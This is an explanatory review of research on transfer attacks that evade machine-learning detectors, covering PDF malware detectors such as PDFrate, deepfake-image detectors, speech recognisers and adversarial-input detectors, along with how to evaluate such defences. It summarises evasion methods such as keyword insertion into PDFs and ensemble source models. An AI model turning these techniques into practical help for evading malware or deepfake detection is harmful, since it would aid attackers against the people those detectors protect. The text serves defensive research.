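Some attacks on MagNet don't need a copy. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that examples built with the L1 norm could get past MagNet even when the attacker was unaware of the defense. It also states that MagNet still stopped Carlini and Wagner's original attack under those conditions. Whether the attacker needed a copy therefore depended on the kind of perturbation.

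### Malware detectors and 100 PDF files

An attacker may need very little data to evade a content detector. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files.

The detectors counted about 100 keywords that describe the structure of a file, such as /Comment or /PageLayout. Adding content to a malicious PDF is easy, but removing content can break it, so the attacker could only raise the counts. Each detector was trained on 500 files, and the attacker had 100 others from the same collection. The attacker also knew the features and the type of classifier.

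Biggio and colleagues trained the attacker's copies on the target detector's labels, which an attacker would normally need queries to get. But the true labels gave similar results, because the detector classified almost every file correctly. An attacker who knew which files were malicious would not have needed to query it.

Their attack also addresses a weakness in the second step of the argument. A copy is likely to agree with the original where both have seen training data, but far from any real file their scores may have little in common. The attack therefore minimises

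ĝ(x) − (λ/n) · Σ k( (x − xᵢ)/h )

where ĝ is the copy's score (higher means more malicious), the xᵢ are n harmless files, and k is larger the closer x is to a given file. The constant h sets how close counts as close, and λ sets how much resembling harmless files matters. With λ = 0, the attack follows only the copy's score. With a large λ, it favours inputs that resemble harmless files, where the copy is more reliable.

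A white-box attacker could almost always evade a linear detector by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The attack kept adding the keyword that the detector most strongly associated with harmless files, which was usually /Linearized, until it reached the allowed maximum. With λ = 0, an attacker with only 100 files succeeded almost as often as the white-box attacker. That many files are probably enough to learn which keywords are typical of harmless files.

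With λ = 0, the attack had little success against neural networks, even when the attacker knew their parameters, because their gradients were close to zero for many malicious files. Making the attack also favor resemblance to harmless files gave it a direction to follow, and it became much more successful whether or not the attacker knew the parameters. Against the linear detector, the same change made the attack less efficient because it led away from the most direct route to evasion.

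These detectors were small, and the researchers trained them for the experiment. The results also depend on the attacker having files from the same collection as the defender's, labelled just as reliably.

### PDFrate, with and without its training data

Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, attacked PDFrate, an online detector that other people had trained. For each PDF a user uploaded, PDFrate returned the percentage of its 1,000 decision trees that classified it as malicious. It used 202 features, such as the number of fonts and the length of the author's name. Its designers had published descriptions of 135 of these, and Šrndić and Laskov could change 68 by inserting text into a part of the file that PDFrate scanned but PDF readers skip, so the malware still worked.

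The training data for one version of PDFrate, about 5,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless files, was public. This let Šrndić and Laskov compare attackers who had these files with attackers who had to collect their own. The second group's substitute dataset was the same size, with malicious files from the scanning service VirusTotal and harmless ones from web searches.

Neither of the two attacks queried PDFrate before the final submission. The mimicry attack changed a malicious file's features to match those of a harmless file. It tried 30 harmless files and kept the version that scored best on the attacker's own model. The gradient attack, from Biggio and colleagues, used a support vector machine as the source model.

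Before the attack, 97 of the 100 malicious test files had a score of 100 percent. An attacker who knew only the features reduced the median score to 42 percent with mimicry and 34 percent with the gradient attack. With the real training data as well, the gradient attack reduced the median to 29 percent. Mimicry reduced it to 28 percent when the attacker had the training data and knew the algorithm. Šrndić and Laskov concluded that the training data was helpful but not crucial, and that knowing the features mattered most.

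The attack did not need an accurate copy of the detector. The support vector machine trained on substitute files was only 61 percent accurate on PDFrate's real training files, and it classified more than a quarter of the malicious test files as harmless before anyone had changed them. Yet using it as the source model brought the median down to 34 percent. A close copy may therefore be enough for evasion but not necessary, if an attacker can learn even from a poor one which changes make a file look harmless.

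The real training data mainly helped the attacker predict the outcome. When Šrndić and Laskov trained their own copy of PDFrate on substitute files, the copy gave the mimicry files a median score of about 18 percent, while the real PDFrate gave the same files 37 percent. When they trained the copy on the real data, its median was 29 percent and the real PDFrate's was 28 percent. This close match strongly supports the first step of the argument, because it occurred even though the copy lacked a third of PDFrate's features and the algorithm makes many random choices during training.

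Whether these scores amount to evasion depends on the threshold, which PDFrate's designers had not specified. With a threshold of 50 percent, at least three quarters of the files would have passed in every attack except mimicry with features alone. With a threshold of 25 percent, PDFrate would have caught more than half the files even in the strongest attack, but would also have flagged more harmless ones. When the threshold was high enough to keep the false-positive rate below 0.5 percent, all the attacks sharply reduced detection.

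The results also show that an attack can lose much of its margin when the models differ. The gradient attack moved every file far onto the harmless side of the support vector machine's boundary, but around 30 percent of PDFrate's trees typically still voted "malicious". Šrndić and Laskov think the attack would have evaded PDFrate perfectly if PDFrate had also been a support vector machine.

### A weaker copy of a deepfake detector

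Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, also attacked another group's detector. The group had pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and then trained it on 720,000 images, half real and half made by the image generator ProGAN. They blurred and compressed training images so the detector would still work on images altered in those ways.

Carlini and Farid trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18, on ProGAN images and the kind of real photographs that ProGAN was trained on. They skipped pretraining and used a simpler training recipe, and their copy made about three times as many errors as the target. They then made adversarial examples on the copy, changing each pixel value by at most 1 on the 0–255 scale.

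They measured success by the AUC, the area under the curve of a detector's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random fake image as more likely to be fake than a random real one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The attack reduced the copy's AUC from 0.85 to 0.003 and the target's from 0.96 to 0.22. The target then did worse than guessing, usually scoring a real photograph as more likely to be fake than an altered fake.

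A white-box attacker could reduce the target's AUC to 0.0005, so attacking through a copy was still less effective than attacking with full access to the detector. AUC averages over all thresholds, and Carlini and Farid don't report what share of the transferred images would have passed at a particular threshold.

The attack tried to change as few pixels as possible and did not require a wide margin on the copy, so many images should have ended up close to the copy's boundary. They probably still fooled the target because it was so fragile. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, an attacker who had the detector's parameters could cut its true-positive rate to 50 percent with an L2 change of 0.02. Reducing an ImageNet classifier with the same architecture to guessing took a change more than 16 times as large. When images lie that close to the boundary, a perturbation can cross it even if it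 follows the target's gradient only roughly.

Carlini and Farid also found a possible source of a shared weakness. The average perturbation that fooled the target had a regular pattern aligned with JPEG's 8-by-8 pixel blocks. They suspected, but had not confirmed, that the detector had learned to use traces of compression in its training images. If so, another network trained on similar images might learn the same cue, and an attack on that cue would transfer even between different architectures.

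### What the successful attacks have in common

In all of these cases, the attacker knew what the detector measured. This was easy for image detectors because their input was the pixels, though the attacker on the density detector also needed the classifier's hidden layer. For PDFrate, knowing two thirds of the features was enough. Šrndić and Laskov did not test an attacker who didn't know the features, and were not aware of any technique for doing so.

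The attacker's data also contained the same distinguishing features as the defender's. On MNIST, both sets came from splitting a single dataset. Carlini and Farid used the same image generator as the defender. The substitute PDF files came from different sources than the defender's, but malicious and harmless files must have differed in some of the same features in both sets, or the attack could not have worked so well. Having the exact training examples seems to matter less than having ones from which a model learns the same distinctions.

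Attackers also designed their examples to evade the detector itself. This made the biggest difference for MagNet, which stopped nearly all examples made to fool only the classifier but almost none made using copies of MagNet. An attack on a content detector is always designed to evade the detector.

Knowledge of the recipe varied more. Those who attacked the adversarial-input detectors used the defender's exact recipe and usually knew the classifier as well. Those who attacked PDFrate and the deepfake detector succeeded with different kinds of model from the target, but less completely. These are the only two cases in which someone other than the attackers had trained the target, so they are better evidence of what an outsider can achieve.

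Finally, the attacker could usually make a larger change than the minimum. A malware author can add extra keywords with almost no drawback, and an automatic detector may accept a digit that looks odd to a person. A stricter limit on changes would reduce this margin, which makes up for an imperfect copy of the detector.

Similar data does not always help this much. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* made matched comparisons of 60 detectors and found that sharing training data raised the success rate of an attack with a confidence margin by 19 percentage points, but raised that of a standard set of attacks by only 3 points.

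## When the data is not enough: pretraining, architecture and secret choices

Those 60 detectors differed in their training data, their architecture and their pretraining, which is the task they learned before deepfake detection. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira measured how much an attacker gains from a source model that matches the target in each of these respects, and found that matching the training data never helped the most.

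### Sixty deepfake detectors

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira trained one detector for every combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. A backbone is the main body of a network, usually a standard architecture that people pretrain on one task and adapt to another. Three backbones were convolutional networks and three were transformers. Half of the detectors were pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs and half to recognise faces. The training sets came from DF40, a collection of fakes made with 40 techniques. Four sets each covered one kind of fake (swapped faces, re-enacted expressions, wholly synthetic faces or edited faces), and the fifth combined all four kinds.

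The researchers used each of the 60 detectors as the source for attacks on the other 59, giving 3,540 pairs. For each source, they altered 2,000 fake images so that the detector would accept them as real, using two methods with the same perturbation budget. The first was a set of three attacks from AutoAttack, a standard collection. The second, CW-EOT, was a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that had to reach a confidence margin and keep working when the image was slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled or noisy. Both methods fooled the source itself on more than 99 percent of images on average, so failures to transfer were not due to a weak attack.

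Comparing simple averages would understate the value of sharing a backbone. No two detectors match in all three respects, so a pair that shares a backbone is less likely to share anything else. One in nine of the same-backbone pairs also has the same training data, compared with one in five of the other pairs.

The researchers instead compared pairs that were alike in everything except the factor they were studying. To measure the effect of the backbone, for example, they could group all pairs in which the source had ImageNet pretraining and learned from swapped faces, while the target had face-recognition pretraining and learned from edited faces. With six backbones on each side, this group contains 36 pairs, of which 6 share a backbone and 30 do not. The difference between the average success rates of these two sets is the effect of the backbone in that group. The researchers averaged this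 difference over 90 of the 100 such groups. They left out the 10 in which the source and target have the same pretraining and data, because the only same-backbone pairs there are detectors attacking themselves.

The table shows how many percentage points each shared factor added to the success rate, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
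|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.3 (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.5 (9.7 to 17.3) |
| Pretraining | 9.4 (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.3 (16.4 to 26.1) |
| Training data | 3.2 (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.0 (14.6 to 23.5) |
| Architecture family, with different backbones | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.8) | 7.1 (4.4 to 9.9) |

Part of the backbone's effect probably comes from shared starting parameters. In 40 of the 90 groups, the source and target had the same kind of pretraining, so two detectors with the same backbone would usually have started from the same pretrained network. The published average combines these groups with the 50 where the pretraining differed.

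Overlapping training data did not always help attacks transfer. The detectors trained on all four kinds of fake had seen every edited face that the edited-face detectors had seen, but CW-EOT succeeded only 13 to 14 percent of the time between these two groups. It succeeded at least 24 percent of the time between the detectors trained on all four kinds and those trained on any other single kind.

### Why the two attacks may differ

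Mamede, Neto and Sequeira suggest that the two attacks exploit different similarities between models. AutoAttack would mostly exploit similarly shaped decision boundaries around an image, which detectors with the same backbone may have even if they learned from different data. CW-EOT would mostly exploit fragile cues that detectors may both rely on if they share data or pretraining, even if their architectures differ.

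The design of CW-EOT fits this explanation. Like random resizing, its transformations should favour perturbations that disturb a broader pattern, which other architectures are more likely to have learned from the same data. This remains a guess, because the researchers did not measure gradients or internal representations. CW-EOT also differs from AutoAttack in requiring a confidence margin, and the researchers did not test the margin and the transformations separately.

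The researchers removed each backbone and each training set in turn, and the largest effects stayed the same. They trained each configuration only once, so they could not check the effect of chance in training. The study also includes no attacker who copies the target's backbone, pretraining and data, because that copy would need a second training run. Attackers in the split-data experiments had such a copy, so the study complements those experiments but can't confirm or refute them.

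### An average source and the best source

The study's low average success rates apply to an attacker who picks one of the other detectors at random as a source. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira also calculated "oracle" success rates, which count an image as a success if any of the permitted sources produced a version that fooled the target.

| Sources | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
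| One source, averaged over all sources | 7.2% | 19.5% | – |
| Best source for each image, from all other detectors | 91.9% | 90.0% | 96.4% |
| Best source for each image, excluding any with the target's backbone or full training set | 29.7% | 62.6% | 64.5% |

The oracle rates are upper bounds for these sources and attacks, because they count an image as a success if the attack worked from any source. We should therefore expect them to be much higher than the average. If each of 59 attempts had an independent 7.2 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed almost 99 percent of the time. An attacker could reach the oracle rate by submitting every version and seeing which ones pass, but not with a single attempt and no feedback. In that case, choosing a source that resembles the target should still work better than choosing at random.

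The last row is more informative for a defender who keeps the backbone and some of the training data secret. The attacker there still has 30 or 40 sources for each target, half of them with the target's kind of pretraining. Since shared pretraining was the most useful factor for CW-EOT, excluding those sources as well would probably have lowered the 62.6 percent, but the researchers don't report that case.

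These results show that a model can be seriously vulnerable even when the average attack success rate is low. Averaged across sources, AutoAttack succeeded on about 7 percent of images, but for more than 90 percent of images, at least one source worked.

### A second deepfake benchmark

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, by Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, reports much higher success rates for single sources. They trained five detectors on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of real and manipulated face videos, and attacked them with a budget of 9/255. FPBA, an attack designed for deepfake detectors, alters an image's frequencies as well as its pixels.

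| Images under attack | Source and target | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | Same model | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| FaceForensics++ | Different models | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| Celeb-DF | Same model | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Celeb-DF | Different models | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas conclude from the Celeb-DF results that an attacker does not need access to the defender's data distribution. Their experiment doesn't support this, because the source models had the same training data as the targets. Only the attacked images came from a different collection, Celeb-DF. The third row therefore shows white-box attacks on unfamiliar images, and the fourth shows attacks from source models trained on exactly the defender's data.

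The detectors were also less accurate on Celeb-DF before any attack, with an average AUC of 0.80 compared with 0.95 on FaceForensics++. The success rate appears to include images that a detector already misclassified, so some of the roughly 50 percent may not be due to the attacks.

The second row is a fairer test of transfer between architectures. In that row, PGD succeeded 89.8 percent of the time, far above the averages in the 60-detector study. All five detectors had the same training data, unlike most pairs in the larger study, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since shared data added only 3 points under AutoAttack. The two studies also used different detectors and attacks and counted successes differently.

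The benchmark gives clearer evidence about defences. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas retrained the detectors on adversarial examples from all three attacks and all five architectures. The average success rate of attacks transferred between different models fell from 68.7 to 6.2 percent on FaceForensics++, but went from 55.8 to 57.0 percent on Celeb-DF. A defender who tested only on images like the training data would have thought retraining had nearly stopped transfer.

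### Speech recognition

In speech recognition, attackers have failed even with the target's exact training data, architecture and settings. In *The Faults in our ASRs*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, an open-source speech-to-text system. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training.

The researchers took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly. They used Carlini and Wagner's speech attack to alter the recordings so that one copy would output a chosen sentence, such as "open the door". This gave them 17,243 adversarial examples. None of these made another copy output the chosen sentence, or even include it among its ten most likely transcriptions.

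They then trained models with the same seed as well, and again nothing transferred. They attribute this to the graphics processors used for training, whose calculations are not exactly repeatable, so two runs with identical settings still produce different models. Nothing transferred with PGD either, across about 240,000 more examples, all of which the source model transcribed as the chosen sentence with high confidence.

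These experiments counted an attack as successful only if the target output the attacker's whole sentence. The researchers also tried the easier goal of making the target output the second most likely transcription of the original recording. For "Mary had a little lamb", this might be "Mary belittled a lamb". Examples with high confidence on the source transferred 40 percent of the time, and those with low confidence 6.5 percent. For the third most likely transcription, the rates were 31 and 3 percent. So the models shared some weaknesses, but not enough for an attacker to make the target output an unrelated sentence.

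### Why whole sentences fail to transfer

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the cause of limited transfer by changing one part of a recogniser at a time. This didn't work with DeepSpeech, because the transfer rate stayed at zero whatever they changed. They therefore built a much smaller system that recognised the spoken numbers one to nine, trained five copies with identical settings, and attacked each copy in turn.

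| Change to the small recogniser | Targeted transfer rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Learned layers replace the fixed formula that summarises the sound's frequencies | 60% |
| A convolutional layer replaces the recurrent layer, which processes the sound in order | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording replaces a character for each short slice | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| More words in each recording | 4% |

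When the recogniser gave each input one label, as an ordinary image classifier does, nearly every example transferred, so speech itself is not the obstacle. A long output probably makes transfer harder because every part of it must be correct. If each of a sentence's 30 characters transferred 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole sentence would transfer only 4 percent of the time. Real errors are not independent, though, and results from a recogniser of nine numbers may not explain everything about DeepSpeech.

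Two later experiments support the view that a more specific goal makes transfer harder. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) attacked a CIFAR-10 image classifier to make it rank its most likely classes in a chosen order. When they fixed only the first class, the attack transferred more than 30 percent of the time. As they fixed more of the order, the rate fell to about 10 percent, which they consider no better than chance. The attack still succeeded on the source model more than 95 percent of the time.

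They also attacked five small speech recognisers with the much easier goal of adding the word "But" to the start of the transcription. These attacks transferred 18 percent of the time on average.

### Replies to the speech result

Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, also found only limited transfer between DeepSpeech and a transformer-based recogniser. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes the explanation, arguing that the examples in the DeepSpeech experiments may have overfitted to the source model, and that the robustness of a perturbation may matter more than how similar the models are. With a method intended to make perturbations more robust, five of ten spoken commands transferred to other models at a moderate noise level.

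Attackers who only want to spoil the transcription have an easier task. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) describes an attack that removes parts of the sound that people hardly miss, without using gradients. Recordings altered to fool Google's model for telephone speech also fooled every other model tested at least 42 percent of the time.

The strongest reply concerns pretraining. Many newer speech recognisers first learn to predict hidden parts of recordings, using large amounts of speech without transcripts, and then learn to transcribe. Olivier and colleagues altered 85 recordings, using two such models to compute the changes and a third to choose which version to keep. The added noise had about a thousandth of the power of the speech.

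The success rate here is the share of the chosen sentence's words that the target transcribed correctly, after subtracting any extra words. This is more lenient than requiring the whole sentence. The rate was 50 to 81 percent on six other models pretrained this way on similar recordings, about 20 percent on two models pretrained on different or additional recordings, and only 6 to 8 percent on four models without this pretraining. Three of those four were trained on the same transcribed recordings as the source models.

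Those models also differed in other ways, so Olivier and colleagues compared versions of one architecture, Wav2Vec2, with and without pretraining. This time they measured the percentage of characters that matched the attacker's chosen sentence. Examples made on pretrained models matched 25 to 46 percent on pretrained targets, but only 4 to 8 percent on targets without pretraining. Examples made on models without pretraining matched only 2 to 3 percent on pretrained targets. Two unrelated sentences match on about 15 to 20 percent of characters, so the attacks failed unless both models were pretrained.

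Olivier and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes models learn more of the same features. Many cues in speech are redundant, so a model trained only to transcribe it can ignore much of the sound, and two such models may rely on different cues. Predicting the sound itself requires nearly all of them. The researchers did not measure whether pretrained models share more features, but the explanation is consistent with the large effect of shared pretraining on CW-EOT in the deepfake study.

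### Starting from the same public model

Shared pretraining helps an attacker most when the target's owner downloaded a public model and trained it further on private data (fine-tuning). Abdullah, Warren and colleagues suspected this in 2020. They knew of only one gradient-based attack that had transferred between speech models, and they thought the makers of its target, a commercial system, had probably fine-tuned the source model.

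In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested this with four public speech models fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. Their attacker had the public model but none of the private training data, and never queried the target. The perturbations had at most about 1/500 of the speech's power and were designed only to spoil the transcription.

The attack raised the average word error rate from 16.4 to 92.6 percent. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Attacks built on the public model were often nearly as effective against the private model as white-box attacks, even when the private model had been fine-tuned on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

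This attacker had the target's architecture and starting parameters but not its fine-tuning data, and still succeeded in spoiling its transcriptions. Keeping the fine-tuning data private therefore offers little protection against this kind of disruption if the starting model is public. The attackers of DeepSpeech had its data and architecture but not its final parameters, and they failed. However, they were trying to make it produce a chosen sentence, which is harder than spoiling a transcription, so the two results don't show that starting parameters always matter more than data.

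A defender can reduce the damage by training against this attacker. When Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned the models on adversarial examples made with the public model, together with other changes, the word error rate under attack fell to 27.8 percent. An early version gave limited protection against attackers who trained a source model with the same defence on their own data. The researchers therefore added examples computed from the gradients of both the public and the private model. This helped substantially against such attackers but somewhat weakened the protection against attacks made with the public model.

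### Choices that the defender keeps secret

The DeepSpeech copies differed by chance, but a defender can also create differences on purpose. One way is to list many possible features, train the detector on a random subset, and keep the subset secret. An attacker who knows the training data, the algorithm and the full list of features still doesn't know which features the detector uses.

The first-order account of transfer gives a rough idea of how much a secret choice of features could help a defender. Suppose a linear detector could use 1,000 equally informative features and its owner secretly picks 100. An attacker who builds a source model with all 1,000 spreads an L2 budget over all of them. The gradient alignment between source and target is √(100/1,000), or about 0.32, so the attacker needs about 3.2 times the budget of someone who knows the subset.

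Under an L∞ budget, the secret gives no protection in this example, because the attacker can change every feature by the full ε, including the 100 that matter. Real detectors are more complicated, because an attacker who edits pixels can't change each feature separately, and a detector trained on fewer features may weight them differently. But the value of a secret choice clearly depends on whether the budget lets the attacker attack all the options at once.

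Some evidence suggests that differences unknown to the attacker can block transfer. The DeepSpeech experiments are the most extreme case, though they did not include an attack on several copies at once. In image forensics, Barni and colleagues found in 2018 that many attacks failed when the source and target had different architectures or training data. *A Transferable Anti-Forensic Attack on Forensic CNNs Using A Generative Adversarial Network* (Zhao, Chen and Stamm, 2021) cites earlier research in which changing only a forensic network's list of classes stopped attacks. For example, one network might answer only "unaltered" or "manipulated", while another names the kind of manipulation.

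### Attacking many choices at once

The main objection to relying on such secrets is that the attacker can prepare for many possible choices. If there are K plausible versions of the detector, the attacker trains a source model for each and looks for one perturbation that works on all of them:

maximise (1/K) · Σⱼ Jⱼ(x + δ), with δ within the budget

where Jⱼ is the loss of source j. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on the dropout detector and on MagNet, both of which relied on random choices, used the same idea and nearly always succeeded.

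Zhao, Chen and Stamm applied this idea to detectors of blurring, added noise and median filtering. They used six architectures and three lists of classes, and gave the attacker and the investigator separate sets of photographs. They trained a network to modify manipulated images so that a group of source models would all classify them as unaltered, instead of computing a new perturbation for each image. The table gives the average share of images that also fooled the investigator's model.

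| Source models | Average success |
|---|---|
| The investigator's own model, plus others with the same architecture | 98% |
| Only the investigator's architecture, trained on different photographs | 68% |
| The investigator's architecture and others, trained on different photographs | 90% |
| Only other architectures, trained on different photographs | 76% |

Using several architectures raised the success rate from 68 to 90 percent. Part of the gain may come from having more source models, since the single-architecture attack used three and most of the multi-architecture attacks used 15. An earlier attack that trained against one source model succeeded only 45 percent of the time on average, even when that model had the investigator's architecture and list of classes.

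Keeping the architecture secret reduced the attack's success rate from 90 to 76 percent. For detectors that only had to distinguish manipulated from unaltered images, it fell from 98 to 89 percent. The changes to the images were small in both cases, with an average PSNR of about 47 dB. These results show that secrecy about the data and architecture gives much less protection against an attacker who uses many different sources, though they don't contradict Barni and colleagues' individual results.

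The averages combine very different results for different models. When the investigator used the SRNet architecture to identify the kind of manipulation, the attack succeeded 97 percent of the time if the attacker's sources included SRNet and 3 percent if they did not. When the investigator used DenseNet for the same task, the attack succeeded 31 percent of the time if the sources included DenseNet and 77 percent if they did not. A secret architecture can therefore block an attack almost completely or not at all. Neither an attacker without access to the target nor a defender who hasn't tested the detector against such an attack can easily tell which will happen.

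Attacking many options together also has limits. The attacker has to guess a range of options that includes the real one, or something like it, and find a single perturbation that works on most of them within the budget. Olivier and colleagues' results suggest that this can be hard when the goal is very specific. They used two sources and switched off random parts of each during the attack, which has a similar effect to adding more sources, but the chosen sentences still hardly transferred to recognisers without pretraining.

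A defender could also make a new random choice for every input instead of keeping one fixed secret. The attacker then can't learn the choice by sending queries, but gets a new chance with every attempt. If an altered image passes one in five random versions of the detector, and the attacker can submit it ten times, it has an 89 percent chance of getting through at least once.

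## What a test against a black-box attacker shows about a detector

Attacks made on a source model may fail against a classifier with an adversarial-input detector either because the detector caught them or because they never fooled the classifier. Only the first is evidence that the detector works, and a single detection rate isn't enough to tell the two apart.

### Four outcomes

Each transferred example either fools the classifier or doesn't, and the detector either flags it or doesn't. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 examples on a source model and sends them all to the target, with these results:

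| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fools the classifier | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Does not fool the classifier | 800 | 50 | 850 |
| Total | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

The detector flagged 89 percent of the examples, but it missed 40 percent (60 of 150) of those that fooled the classifier, which are the ones that matter.

If a is the share of examples that fool the classifier and m is the share of those that the detector misses, then

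joint evasion rate = a × m = 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06

Without a detector, the attacker would succeed 15 percent of the time, so the detector lowers the success rate by 9 percentage points. The other 85 percent of attacks fail because they transfer poorly.

A second detector might flag 140 of the 150 successful examples but only 400 of the 850 failures. Its overall detection rate would be only 54 percent, but the attacker's success rate would fall to 1 percent. The first detector would still rank higher by overall detection rate, even though it misses more of the successful examples.

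Flagging a failed attack can still be useful. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, point out that an operator who knows about an attack can respond to it, for example by blocking the sender or repeating a medical scan. This benefit is different from stopping attacks that would otherwise have worked, so it needs to be reported as a separate number.

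None of this applies to a content detector, where any attack that passes has succeeded.

### Two tests in which about 85 percent of attacks failed

Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, combined the density detector with a new training method that encourages the classifier to spread its remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes. This should pack natural images of a class closely together in the last hidden layer, making it harder for an adversarial example to look typical.

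For their black-box test, Pang and colleagues made adversarial examples on a ResNet-32 and tried them on a ResNet-56. They used a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that also tries to evade the density detector. Fewer than 15 percent of the examples fooled the ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, and fewer than half did on MNIST. The researchers concluded that the attack was ineffective even though the two networks were very similar.

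On CIFAR-10, however, more than 85 percent of the attacks would have failed with no detector at all. The joint evasion rate must be below 15 percent, but that limit comes entirely from poor transfer. The evidence about the detector is its AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| | Source with ordinary training | Source with the new training |
|---|---|---|
| Target with ordinary training | 0.750 | 0.908 |
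| Target with the new training | 0.891 | 0.849 |

In both rows, the detector did worse when the attacker had trained the source the same way as the target. Against such an attacker, the new training raised the AUC from 0.750 to 0.849, which is a real improvement if the figures describe successful attacks.

The published AUC may not show how well the detector catches attacks that fool the classifier. In an earlier test, Pang and colleagues counted only examples that fooled the classifier, but they don't mention this restriction when describing the transfer test. If the AUC covers all the transferred examples, it is a weighted average of the AUC for the successful ones and the AUC for the failures. With 85% failures, a detector that ranked every failure correctly and every successful attack wrongly would score 0.85, almost exactly the published figure. Such an extreme case is unlikely, but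 the AUC alone can't rule it out.

About 85 percent of attacks also failed in a test in *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* (Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath, 2020), but for the opposite reason. The attacker can change only a small rectangle of an image, called a patch, but can change it a great deal. The detector subtracts a denoised copy of the image from the original and passes the difference, where a patch tends to stand out, to a small neural network. The detector also flags any image for which the classifier's two highest logits are too close together.

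Arvinte and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the classifier's parameters, the detector's training data and the detector's labels for that data. They used this information to train a copy of the detector that agreed with the original on 98 percent of the validation data. They then made high-confidence examples that fooled both the classifier and the copy, using 40 patches for each of 256 CIFAR-10 images. Every example fooled the classifier, but only 15.22 percent also got past the real detector.

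The detector provided all the protection in this test, since the attacker would have succeeded 100 percent of the time without it. The test also shows that a close copy of a detector isn't always enough to evade it, because a copy that agreed with the original on 98 percent of ordinary data poorly predicted which attacks would pass. The attacker already had the classifier, so the 100 percent success rate doesn't show that patches transfer between classifiers.

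### Transferred examples can be harder to detect

Many detectors learn from adversarial examples that the defender makes using the classifier itself. In *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether such detectors also recognise examples made using other models. The classifier was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUC of three existing detection methods and one version of their own method. Each figure is an average across six detectors, each trained on examples from a different attack.

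| Method | Examples made on the classifier | One ordinary source | Two ordinary sources | One adversarially trained source | Two adversarially trained sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Reconstruction (Gao and colleagues) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

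The three older methods did little or no better than guessing against two adversarially trained sources. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the methods' reliance on the classifier, which supplies both the training examples and the internal activations that the detectors inspect. Gao and colleagues' own method rebuilds each image with a network trained on normal images, then uses a neural network's activations to measure how much the rebuilt image differs from the original. The version shown takes these activations from a separate pretrained network, which generally worked better than using the classifier's own. This supports their explanation, although even this version did much worse against adversarially trained sources.

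The four outcomes matter here too, because missing a failed attack does no harm. Gao and colleagues don't say whether they removed the transferred examples that failed to fool the classifier. Suppose 30 percent of the transferred examples fooled it and the detector had an AUC of 0.95 on those, while the rest looked like ordinary noise and gave an AUC of 0.5. The combined AUC would be about 0.64, even though the detector worked well on the dangerous inputs. Gao and colleagues count noisy images as normal if the classifier still gets them right, and a failed adversarial example is much like one of those images.

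The drop is therefore a good reason to test detectors on transferred examples, but it doesn't measure how many successful attacks they would miss. Excluding the failed attacks from the test would measure that.

### From a failed attack to a robust detector

"A black-box attack failed, so the detector is robust" depends on four assumptions:

- The detector stopped the attack, which would otherwise have worked.
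- The attack was about as strong as this kind of attacker could make it.
- The source models were about as useful as those a real attacker would have.
- A real attacker would not know more than the tested one, or learn more by querying the target.

The test by Pang and colleagues falls short on all four points. Most of the attacks would have failed even without the detector. The attack searched for small changes and appears to have used no confidence margin. A larger margin can make adversarial examples transfer often when they otherwise almost never would, as it did against detectors of edited photographs. Each test also used examples from only one source architecture, but in the deepfake study, attacks with a low average success rate could work on most images when the best source was used.

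The white-box test shows how much an attacker could gain from more knowledge. On CIFAR-10 with the new training, the detector scored 88 percent of white-box examples as at least as typical as the median training image. A threshold strict enough to catch them would also flag around half of natural images. The new training did make evasion harder, raising the average change the attacker needed per pixel value from 1.26 under ordinary training to 3.89, on the 0–255 scale.

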